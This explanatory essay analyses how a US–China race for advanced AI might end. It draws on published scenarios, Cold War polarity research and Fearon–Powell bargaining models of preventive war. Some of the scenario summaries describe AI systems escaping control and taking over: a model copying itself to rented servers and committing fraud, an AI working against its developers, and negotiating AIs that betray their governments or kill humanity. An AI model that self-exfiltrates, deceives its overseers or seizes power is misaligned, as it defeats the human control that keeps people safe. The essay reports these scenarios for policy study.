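# How an AI arms race between states might end: war, one dominant power, or a lasting divided world

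## The question and its terms

In an AI arms race, states compete for the lead in advanced artificial intelligence because each expects the leader to gain military and economic power over the rest. The usual example is the United States and China. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes two ways the same race could end. In "Hot war", Chinese troops land on Taiwan and the two powers strike each other's data centres. In "Multipolar world", a nuclear standoff over Taiwan leads to a truce that neither side trusts and a world of three rival blocs.

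### Two questions about the ending

Whether an AI arms race involves war and how power is distributed when it ends are separate questions. Much writing on the subject conflates them, as if dominance had to come by conquest or a divided world had to be peaceful. In "Hot war", the race leads to fighting, but the account ends before anyone has won, with the United States warning that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

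One state could become dominant with or without a war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in June 2024 to compete hard for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that under his plan the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. It would then have to either intimidate Beijing into accepting American terms or disarm China and overthrow its government with bearable losses. They call this a tall order. The two versions of the plan fill the upper half of the table below.

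| | No direct war between the main rivals | Direct war between the main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **One state dominates** | The United States reaches superintelligence first, and China gives in to intimidation | The United States uses superintelligence to disarm China and overthrow its government |
| **Two or more powers remain** | The distrustful truce and three blocs of "Multipolar world" | Fighting over Taiwan wrecks data centres in both countries, then stops with both governments and both nuclear arsenals in place |

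The fighting in "Hot war" could go on to produce either of the outcomes in the right-hand column.

Three terms name these possibilities. Acute conflict is direct war between the main rivals, by conventional, cyber or nuclear means. Sustained polarisation is a long period in which hostile blocs arm, spy and threaten but avoid direct war. A concentrated outcome is one in which a single state, or one group within it, holds AI capability that no rival can check. The line between the first two is blurred in practice. In the same scenario, months before the landing on Taiwan, an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site, and China disrupts power grids near American data centres. Neither government treats these attacks as the start of a war.

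The words "or one group within it" also matter. In "Big AI", another scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, five American companies divide the world market among themselves, other countries cannot catch up, and the firms threaten to leave the European Union if it does not relax its rules. There is no war, and the companies gain at least as much power as the US government does. Governments might also reach a negotiated settlement, which the table leaves out, or people might lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence that escaped human control might rule over every state, including the one that built it.

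### Polarity and polarisation

Polarity is the number of great powers in the world: one (unipolar), two (bipolar) or several (multipolar). Polarisation is the degree to which states have gathered into hostile camps around those powers. We need both terms because we cannot infer how the remaining powers get on from their number alone.

The Cold War shows that bipolarization can change while bipolarity does not. Rapkin, Thompson and Christopherson (1979), in *Bipolarity and Bipolarization in the Cold War Era*, measured the two separately from 1948 to 1973. Military power remained bipolar throughout, but the clustering of other states around the two superpowers fell from high to moderate to low, and by 1972 the indexes no longer detected it.

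The two forms of bipolarity seem to affect war differently. *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman's 1984 study of the major powers between 1816 and 1965, found that wars tend to be smaller when two states hold most of the power, but that war becomes more likely when alliances harden into two camps. Wayman explains the first effect by arguing that a superpower can safely abandon a reckless ally, whereas Germany in 1914 felt that it could not abandon Austria-Hungary. He argues that tight camps make war more likely because they leave few states in the middle to mediate and few shared interests across the divide.

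This evidence is correlational, and the alliance effect holds only for the twentieth century; the nineteenth-century data seem to go against it. Wayman also concedes that a clash between nuclear superpowers could still escalate into a very severe war. Even so, his reasoning gives grounds for worry about "Multipolar world". In that story, the European Union stops being a mediator and becomes a third bloc with its own advanced AI, while alliances inside each bloc tighten with every crisis.

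Analysts disagree about the polarity of the world in which a race would start, that is, how many great powers it has. The *Munich Security Report 2025* describes three views. Some analysts still see one superpower, because the United States accounts for almost 40 per cent of the world's nominal defence spending and China spends less than half as much as the United States. Others see two, because on almost every dimension China is already a stronger challenger than the Soviet Union was at its peak. A third group sets a lower bar for great-power status and sees several. In the Munich Security Conference's own survey of the G7 countries, Brazil, India, China and South Africa, about a third of respondents thought the United States still dominates, another third named the United States and China together, and about a quarter thought power was spread among more countries.

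### The technology and the fears it raises

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. An example would be a single system that could do the work of a programmer, a tax lawyer and an army logistics planner. Definitions vary in how much they require. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, requires human-level cognitive abilities, while Rendall and colleagues require a match with the most competent humans on most tasks. This may partly explain why a few experts think AGI has already arrived and others expect it to take years.

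Superintelligence lies well beyond that. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. One example would be a system that designed new weapons, and the defences against them, faster than any human staff could follow. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems took over the work of improving AI and each generation built the next one more quickly. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether it will happen.

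All of this needs compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute is separate from know-how. In the "Arms race" scenario, for example, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's models, but China then struggles to run them efficiently on its own chips.

Governments most fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. The standard example is a superintelligence that could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that let nothing through, so that the enemy could no longer retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. Other sceptics expect espionage to erase any lead before its holder could use it. Even if the sceptics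 are right, a government that believes such an advantage is possible may act on that belief.

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind, even if none of them wants conquest. In the "Arms race" scenario, an American president who fears that China will pull ahead sets up a secret programme with the three leading AI companies. China finds out and combines its own companies and the state in a single consortium.

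Fear of a rival's strength can also lead a state to strike first, and strategists distinguish two motives. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by bombing data centres years before they could produce superintelligence. The usual explanation for such attacks is a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot bind itself to keep its promises once it is strong. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to attack, as when a government in a crisis launches missiles because the other side seems about to launch. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they think the danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way on the other side.

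### Whether "arms race" is the right name

American politicians use the phrase "arms race" freely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". It links such talk to the move away from regulation in the United States.

Scholars are more reluctant to use the term "arms race". Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. The same AI model might help run a hospital and an artillery battery, whereas a nuclear warhead is only a weapon.

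This distinction affects how a race could be stopped. Inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and both may think they would win a war. Restraint also does more economic harm. A state that gives up warheads loses nothing that its economy needs, whereas in "Multipolar world" the attempt to police military AI ends in sweeping limits on commercial AI and a market crash. The scholars in Hatz's review do accept that a broad technology race, which the phrase "arms race" fits only loosely, could contain an arms race in the strict sense, over military applications.

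Another objection is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this argument and the claim that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the early nuclear contest, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China, which a government intent on winning would not be expected to do. China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

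The qualification "in public" matters because policy debate inside the Chinese government is closed to outsiders, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* acknowledges. Scholars have to infer intentions from official messages and successive drafts of rules, so the evidence supports "not visibly racing" better than "not racing". The evidence could also go out of date quickly, since Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if enough Americans insist that it already is.

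### Who takes part

Most accounts treat only the United States and China as contenders for the lead. Companies build most of the AI in both countries, and they are not simply instruments of the state. In "Big AI" they become powers in their own right. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the American lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and a commercial interest in the outcome.

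Some smaller states matter because of what they supply. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the industry depends on the Netherlands for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. American firms such as Nvidia design the leading AI chips. Each of these steps is a chokepoint in the chip supply. Beijing also claims Taiwan, so an AI race adds a new motive to a dispute that could have led to war without it.

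Other states could give one side the advantage or mediate between them. In the "Arms race" scenario, Britain and India lead the diplomacy after China proposes a pause in military AI, and the European Union later helps to place auditors in data centres and chip factories. Russia plays little part in the AI contest but has a nuclear arsenal comparable to the American one, so any settlement that unsettled nuclear deterrence would have to take Russia into account.

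### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI arms race between states has ended, and nobody has observed how states behave when one of them has superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think its effects are very hard to predict, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond. They write that asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The available evidence is of several kinds, each with a weakness.

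Written scenarios let a reader check whether a chain of events is coherent, but they give no probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking. Bargaining theory and formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Researchers can measure how far the leading AI systems are ahead of their followers today, but this may be a poor guide to the gap once AI does most of the research. Past arms races and preventive attacks are real cases, but they all involved other technologies. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the cases differ, because it is also informative to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

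In wargames, researchers put people or language models into an imagined crisis and record their choices, but none of the players faces real ruin. Forecasters give probabilities, but there are no earlier AI races to test their accuracy on. The conduct of governments so far is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only the opening stage. Several of these methods also assume that a lead in AI turns into power over other states. When methods that share this assumption agree on an ending, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

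## Written scenarios and their endings

A written scenario is a dated story about the future that its writers try to keep consistent with what they know of technology and politics. Scenarios are the only kind of evidence that follows an AI race step by step from a recognisable present to an ending. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government's guide to this kind of work, planners first find out what is changing, then write scenarios to see what the changes could mean, and then test their policies against those scenarios.

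### How writers build a scenario

The Centre for Future Generations has published its method, so readers can see where its team relied on judgement. The team began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, including a public backlash, a global recession and poor security at AI companies. It then dropped those that mainly cause or result from other factors on the list, which left nine.

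The team turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition. Automated AI research, for instance, means that AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster. A strategic AI rivalry exists once Washington and Beijing have each launched very large projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to beat the other to a decisive strategic advantage. The definitions are not always consistent. A "narrow" American lead over China is less than a year in one place and at least a year in another.

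The next step, morphological analysis, is to list every combination of answers and remove the inconsistent ones. Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The team judged small groups of answers, so each rejected pair removed many combinations at once. For example, rejecting a US–China AI rivalry without automated AI research removed 128 of the 512. The team rejected this pair because they thought AI would probably not become a national security priority unless it was speeding up its own development.

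Two powers could compete for decades over drones, hacking tools and targeting software without AI ever taking over research. Such a slow contest may be the easiest route to a long hostile balance, but none of the Centre's scenarios includes it. In "Plateau", its scenario of stalled progress, talk of an arms race fades and military AI becomes one priority among many.

The team excluded two factors that bear directly on how a race ends from its final nine. It left out a Chinese move against Taiwan because it mainly causes other things. It also left out decisive strategic advantage, defined as AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence, because superintelligence would probably bring it about. Sceptics such as Fearon doubt that it would. The scenarios therefore treat this advantage as a likely result of superintelligence, although a reader might have wanted them to vary it.

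The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year and sent them to a panel of 20 experts from universities, civil society and government. The panel's comments changed "Arms race" a good deal. The Centre had first assumed that a state-backed race would lead to acute conflict. Some of the feedback suggested that governments might act more cautiously and settle into sustained polarisation, so the team added a second ending, "Multipolar world", which no combination of the nine factors had generated.

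The Centre also included figures in its scenarios. In "Arms race", the computing power used for the largest training run at first grows by a factor of 3.25 a year, and in "Hot war" the invasion of Taiwan slows its growth. The team chose these figures largely to match the storylines, so they only illustrate the scenarios and can't be used to test them.

### The story up to July 2028

"Arms race" rests on four assumptions. The American and Chinese governments both believe advanced AI will decide which of them is stronger. The United States leads, and China's efforts to catch up provoke American countermeasures. Nobody can check who is training which systems. Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, which lets Washington severely limit China's computing power and makes Taiwan a more tempting target.

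The Centre for Future Generations begins its scenario in mid-2025, during a trade war between the United States and China. Spy agencies in both countries get early access to their companies' best models and use them for hacking. American analysts, helped by AI, find evidence that China is preparing to invade Taiwan in 2029. Classified wargames suggest that the United States might fail to defend the island even if it tried.

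In the second half of 2026 the leading American company, which the Centre calls FrontierAI, shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. The President worries that an electricity shortage will hold back American data centres while China catches up. He starts the secret programme with the three leading AI companies, in government-owned data centres cut off from outside networks. Only 200 people know the truth about it.

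China finds out quickly. Its new consortium pools the companies' computing power, and the government orders the chipmaker SMIC to prioritize AI chips over phone chips. Beijing also decides to steal FrontierAI's models, but it waits because later models will be worth more and it will probably get only one chance, since the Americans would tighten their security after a theft.

The theft happens in 2027, with the help of an employee who has worked at FrontierAI for two years. Washington discovers it but says nothing in public. It starts probing Chinese networks for weaknesses, and a month later, without warning the European Union, it stops European firms from selling chipmaking tools or spare parts to China. The President of the European Commission retaliates by hinting in a speech that the secret American programme exists. The quarrel subsides only when Washington threatens to withdraw American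 AI products from Europe.

By June 2027 China has caught up in capability, although its chips run the stolen models poorly. The United States then pulls ahead again because its programme has large numbers of AI agents working on research, while China lacks the infrastructure and some of the unwritten know-how. China keeps an advantage in drones, manufacturing capacity and electricity supply.

In February 2028 the United States retaliates for the theft with a cyberattack on China's main AI site, which sets China back about a month. China's counterattack on power grids does little harm, because the American data centres have gas-powered generators. The Chinese President now sees projections that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, and he fears that such a system could neutralise his nuclear arsenal.

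In a worldwide broadcast in July 2028, he proposes that both countries pause their military AI programmes and links the proposal to Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. Many countries voice partial support. The American government refuses because it could not reliably check that China was complying.

### The landing and the blockade

Both endings open one month after the broadcast. In "Hot war", Chinese troops land on Taiwan while cyberattacks hit the island's infrastructure and American military networks across the Pacific. The United States strikes back at Chinese digital and military systems. Missiles hit American bases in Japan and the Philippines. Both militaries have handed much of their command structure to machines, and retaliation follows within seconds.

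Thousands of American drones then rise from storage units hidden in warehouses, and explosions destroy the plants of Taiwan's leading chipmaker. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours. As the fighting turns in America's favour, the Chinese President risks precision strikes on data centres in the United States, and several hit their targets. The story ends after the Americans hit data centres in China and issue their nuclear warning.

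In "Hot war", fear of American superintelligence helps to bring on the invasion, but the strikes on data centres come only after the war has begun. The losing side launches them to cut off AI that American forces are using in battle, rather than to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

In "Multipolar world", Chinese ships encircle Taiwan instead. The United States gives China 72 hours to lift the blockade. China replies that it will not rule out nuclear action unless the Americans halt their secret AI work. The American President backs down enough to allow a bargain, in which each side pauses certain military AI programmes. China lifts important tariffs and guarantees supplies of the minerals needed for chips and batteries. The United States promises no further restrictions on AI hardware and no attacks on Chinese infrastructure.

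Neither government can tell whether the other is keeping the deal. Each knows where the other's large data centres are but suspects it has hidden ones. The European Union and several neutral countries arrange for outside auditors, cameras and hardware tracking, but the auditors soon cannot tell civilian from military use, because engineers have learned to improve a model with small amounts of carefully chosen data, and this computing work looks the same as ordinary customer use. Governments respond with the sweeping commercial restrictions that help to crash the markets.

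Crises continue, in which one side accuses the other of cheating, cyberattacks follow, and then threats of missile strikes. Each time, both governments decide not to go to war over intelligence they cannot verify, and afterward they give the monitors more authority. By early 2029 the European Union argues that it cannot police technology it does not understand and wins permission to build its own advanced AI under joint American and Chinese supervision, creating the third bloc. The hope is to avoid war for two more years, by which time tamper-proof chips may have replaced the existing ones.

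### What separates the two endings

The two endings share every event up to the end of July 2028, so the intensity of the race, the size of the American lead and the poor state of verification are the same in both. The Chinese President then chooses a landing in one version and a blockade in the other, and the American President chooses to fight or to bargain. The Centre gives no reason why China's leader would prefer one to the other. Its story shows that both endings are conceivable from the same starting point, but it does not identify a structural factor that determines which one occurs.

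The story suggests that the form of the first hostile move may matter more than the state of the AI race. The landing comes together with cyberattacks on American forces, so Washington is under attack before it can negotiate, while the blockade leaves three days for talks. But this contrast is fictional and does not show that real governments would behave the same way.

The second ending is also hard to reconcile with the earlier refusal. In July the Americans reject a pause because they cannot verify it. Some weeks later they accept one that they still cannot verify, because the alternative might be nuclear war. Poor verification therefore cannot fully explain the refusal. It makes a deal risky, and the Americans accept that risk once the threat is large enough. This suggests that an agreement may be hard to reach earlier, when it would be safer.

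Both stories end soon after the split. "Hot war" ends before anyone tests the nuclear warning. "Multipolar world" ends in 2029, which is early to claim a lasting balance. Before the crisis, the United States was supposedly months away from superhuman AI. Both sides suspect secret sites, but the Centre does not describe what happens if one of those sites succeeds. The truce could begin a period of sustained polarisation or only delay one state's dominance.

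No ending to "Arms race" has one state win. The Centre warns elsewhere that AI may concentrate power on an unprecedented scale, and the race in its story is almost entirely about such power. But neither version shows the United States reaching superintelligence and using it against China.

### How other scenarios divide the future

The Centre's own "Diplomacy" scenario is a useful comparison because it includes the same two powers and a fictional FrontierAI. The scenario appears in *Advanced AI*, a collection of the Centre's storylines (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), and begins with governments too slow and too badly informed to create large military AI programmes. In late 2027 a FrontierAI system called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through online fraud. Although the sum is small, the incident shocks the public, and AI safety moves to the top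 of the diplomatic agenda.

Washington and Beijing still distrust each other and cannot inspect each other's secret laboratories, so they agree on something narrower than the pause in "Arms race". Both may continue to develop AI internally, but they bar their companies from releasing more capable models to the public and ban open-source models above a set amount of training compute. A ban on public release is much easier to check than a ban on research, but it allows military work to continue out of sight.

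"Diplomacy" then splits according to whether researchers learn to detect and correct deception in AI systems. In "Licensed Utopia" they do, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. In "Unstable Pause" that research falls behind. In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new American president to loosen the restrictions, and after weeks of consultation the administration announces a limited trial of powerful research systems. China copies the move within days, and generals on both sides treat the trials as a sprint for advantage. The ending depends partly on scientific progress, whereas in "Arms race" it depends on the decisions of two men.

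The same is partly true of *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. The story splits into two endings after staff at the leading American company find signs that their best system is working against them, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue. In the "race" ending, the committee continues. American and Chinese AI systems later negotiate what looks like an arms-control deal, and the AI that comes out of it kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops and builds a system it can trust. The United States keeps its lead and makes a deal with China, whose own AI secretly betrays Beijing, and an American-led world order follows.

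The United States and China arm heavily in both endings but do not go to war. The good ending and the catastrophic one both include a US–China deal, but what matters is whom the AI systems negotiating it serve. Neither ending produces a lasting balance between hostile blocs, because superintelligence ends the contest within a few years.

RAND, an American research organisation, produced a broader set of scenarios. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers. The eight final scenarios combine two kinds of competition, a tight race among several developers or a lead by one, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because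 something halts its development.

Four of the eight scenarios bear most directly on how a race between states would end. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, try to deny each other research and chips, and compete to make other countries dependent on their systems. RAND counts this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its current edge. In "The New '90s", the United States develops AGI more than a year before anyone else, its export controls and tight security hold, and it decides who gets access. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China becomes dominant by adopting AGI faster and exporting surveillance technology. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it is falling permanently behind and may use force, perhaps over Taiwan.

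The grid seems to supply the structural factor that "Arms race" lacks. Rough equality goes with a cold war, and a clear lead goes with either dominance or a hot war. But the RAND team placed the stories in the grid by judgement, and they warn that its two axes influence each other.

Even within the row where one developer leads, similar starting points can lead to different endings. "The New '90s" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" both begin with a growing American lead that chip restrictions help to sustain, but the first ends peacefully and the second violently. Much again depends on China's choice, here whether to accept its position. For the peaceful version, Pavel and colleagues assume that America's adversaries have become too weak to mount a challenge. For the violent one, they compare China with Japan before Pearl Harbor, though they concede that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear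 weapons and deep ties to the world economy.

Pavel and colleagues call the danger in that scenario "preemptive", although an attack by a China that fears decline would be preventive. They also note that even a mistaken belief in AGI's importance could start the war.

RAND's "The Corked Bottle" describes another kind of balance. An AI accident frightens governments into a treaty, which the United States and China both sign and evade. The distrust and patchy inspections resemble those in the Centre's "Multipolar world", where a nuclear threat leads to the truce. The similar outcomes are mild evidence that an unreliable truce does not depend on one particular crisis.

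Two government exercises are less useful for this question. The UK Government Office for Science also used morphological analysis for its scenarios of AI in 2030, but international relations are only one of the things it varies, and its stories deal mainly with safety, misuse and the effects of AI on work. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, advises governments to prepare for a full range of AI futures, including superintelligence within five years. Its list of risks includes countries slow to adopt AI declining in economic and military power, which would be a way of losing a race without a war or an ultimatum.

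The table compares the sets that follow a contest between states to some kind of end.

| Scenario set | What separates the endings | War between the main rivals | Dominance by one state | Lasting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, "Arms race" | China's first move over Taiwan and the American response | "Hot war", which stops at a nuclear warning | No | "Multipolar world", followed only into 2029 |
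| Özcan and colleagues, "Diplomacy" | Whether researchers learn to keep advanced AI under control | No | No | A licensing treaty, or an unstable pause |
| *AI 2027* | Whether the leading American project slows down after a warning | No | American leadership in one ending, rule by AI in the other | No |
| Pavel and colleagues | How concentrated AGI development is, and whom it benefits | "Mushroom Cloud Computing", which stops as the danger of war rises | "The New '90s" or "Authoritarian Advantage" | "Cold War 2" or "The Corked Bottle" |

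The column on war has the largest gap. Neither war story describes who wins, what is left of the AI industry, or whether the survivors start racing again, so the scenarios are almost no help in judging whether a war would leave one dominant state or two damaged ones.

The sets are also more closely connected than their different publishers suggest. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, advised the Centre for Future Generations, and the Centre used that project's estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for its own. Three people from the Canadian think tank also advised the Centre, as did Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank as one of their managers. Several of the sets have the United States and China racing towards self-improving AI partly because they draw on a shared conversation among a small group of specialists.

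### What a convincing story is worth

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. Suppose that "Arms race" needs eight main events before its endings divide, including the secret programme, the theft and the refused pause, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before it. These figures are invented, and they are generous. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8 to the power of eight, or about 17 per cent. If the two endings were then equally likely, each would have about an 8 per cent chance. Any further detail, such as the drones in the warehouses, can only lower that figure.

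People tend to judge a detailed scenario more probable than one of its parts, although it cannot be. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment at a congress of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, because the invasion supplied a cause that made the break in relations easy to imagine.

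"Hot war" affects readers in the same way. Most people have little basis for judging whether the United States and China will fight in 2028, but after reading about the theft, the power cuts, the broadcast and the landing, they begin to see war as the natural result.

War can still be quite probable even if any one detailed path to it is very improbable. Its probability is the sum over every path that leads to it, including accidents at sea, a crisis in Korea and quarrels that nobody has thought of. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss war because one scenario's drones in warehouses seem far-fetched.

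The scenario writers' main reply is that they were not forecasting. The Centre considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to examine each future and the decisions that lead there. Pavel and colleagues say their scenarios "are not meant to be predictions" and that they picked futures for their impact, including some of low probability. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". On this view, a scenario is worth preparing for even if it will probably never happen.

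Scenarios can be useful for testing a policy even if they never come true. In RAND's "The New '90s", limits on chip exports help secure American leadership, but in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", from the same set, the same kind of limits contribute to the fear that could drive China to attack. A planner who read only the first story would miss that danger, and a planner who read both could notice it without estimating how likely either story is.

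The reply is less satisfying when the planner has to choose. Suppose tighter limits make both American dominance and war more likely. Whether to adopt them then depends on how much each probability changes, and the planner cannot get those numbers from the scenarios. Likelihood also enters the exercise earlier than the writers' disclaimers suggest, because the Centre made a rough judgement of it when discarding combinations it considered implausible. Readers see only the futures that it kept.

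The dates need similar caution. Two of the Centre's writers, Juijn and Özcan, also contributed to a RAND report at the end of 2025, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which judged that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. In "Arms race", the Chinese leadership faces superhuman American AI before 2029, which is towards the fast end of what the scenario's own writers later thought plausible. A slower timetable would give both governments more time to work on verification, but also to steal, sabotage and arm.

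## Bargaining theory: why a shift in power can lead to war

In "Arms race", the two presidents fight in one version and bargain in the other, and the Centre for Future Generations does not explain why they differ. Political scientists use bargaining theory, which treats war as a failed negotiation, to try to work out when leaders in that position would fight. A reader can change the theory's assumptions, such as how likely each side is to win, and see whether the conclusion still holds.

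### The puzzle of a costly war

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the terms the fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states that know this sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

In his example, two players have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of the money. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The costs of war create this range of acceptable deals, and higher costs widen it.

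This means some familiar explanations of war are incomplete. A state may expect to gain from a war, and no world government exists to stop it from fighting, but it could still gain more from a deal. Fearon makes the same objection to the usual account of preventive war. The rising state has good reason to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions. A good explanation has to show why those concessions fail to prevent war.

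Fearon treats each state as a single rational decision-maker. He sets aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war, and leaders who enjoy its gains while soldiers and citizens suffer, although he thinks both matter in practice. Real governments may therefore fight even when none of the causes in his theory is present.

### Why deals fail

One obstacle is private information. Leaders know more than their rivals do about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they have a motive to bluff because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia, when many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt. Japan could not correct them by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its war plans would have made them less likely to work.

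A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when both sides have all the facts, because no court or police force can make a state keep its word.

The last obstacle is a stake that the two sides cannot divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually compensate the side that gives up the stake with money or concessions on another issue.

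Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. If two rivals for a throne would each have an even chance of winning a war, they could toss a coin instead and get the same odds without any deaths. But the loser of the toss could still go to war. The same argument applies to an AI race in which only one state can be the first to reach superintelligence. The two governments could in principle agree to share the benefits, whoever got there first, but the loser would have no way to hold the winner to the agreement.

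Surprise attacks create a similar difficulty. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He shows that no peaceful deal can hold if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if striking first raises a state's chance of victory from 40 to 60 per cent, peace requires those costs to be at least a fifth of the value at stake. Fearon thinks this incentive for pre-emptive attack rarely causes a war alone and more often makes other disputes harder to settle. AI-run cyberattacks that depended on surprise could make disputes harder to settle in the same way.

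### When a declining state prefers war

Fearon also built a simple model of preventive war, which Powell later generalised. In it, a rising state and a declining state dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 every year. Both discount the future, so next year's benefit is worth only a fraction d of this year's. With d = 0.9, the whole stream of benefits is worth 10. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 this year and p2 in any later year, and the winner would keep everything for good. Fighting inflicts losses worth c on the declining state, in the same units.

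If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the most that the rising state can offer it this year is the entire benefit, which is 1. From next year the rising state will demand as much as its new strength allows. It will leave the declining state only what that state could expect from fighting then, or nothing if fighting would be worse than nothing. The declining state therefore prefers war now when

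(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d·max{0, (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c}.

The table works this out for two states that are evenly matched this year, so that p1 = 0.5, with d = 0.9.

| Case | p2 | c | Value of war now | Best value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.55 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| Large shift, ruinous war | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

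In the middle case, both states would do better than by fighting if the rising state kept a promise to hand over 0.45 every year forever. The promise would be worth 4.5 to the declining state, more than war would bring, and would leave the rising state with 5.5, more than it could expect from fighting now. But after a year the declining state could gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state could break the promise. The declining state attacks now because it foresees this.

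A shift in power can lead to war even if neither state is greedy or deceitful and the declining state does not expect an invasion. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He adds that the rising state could avoid the war by limiting its growth in strength or by sharing the sources of that strength. In an AI race, sharing might mean giving the declining state chips or access to models.

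A war that costs as much as a nuclear war might, as in the bottom row, keeps the peace on terrible terms. The declining state gets everything for one year and then nothing. That is a concentrated outcome without a war, and a reader who saw only the word "peace" in the table might mistake it for a stable balance. With a shift of this size, war stops paying once it costs 4, which is two-fifths of everything at stake. (Fearon's published formula leaves out the floor of zero, so it would wrongly predict war in the bottom row.)

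The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the value that peace would save. Suppose the rising state's chance of victory still goes from 0.5 to 0.9, but by five percentage points a year over eight years. The declining state then never does better by starting a war that destroys a value of 1, because it loses only a little each year by waiting. AI that gradually made one economy more productive would resemble this slow shift, while an intelligence explosion would resemble the sudden one if it turned into military power as quickly as some people expect.

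Powell also describes a route to war that doesn't require a change in the balance of power. A state that deters an attack has to keep paying for the forces that deter it. If it spends 0.1 a year on them for ever, the total comes to 1, as much as the cheap war in the table. A government that tires of this expense may go to war to remove the threat, so sustained polarisation can become less stable as its costs mount.

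### An attack that only buys time

The model assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. An attack on an AI programme might not, because the researchers and published science would probably survive, and the rival could rebuild.

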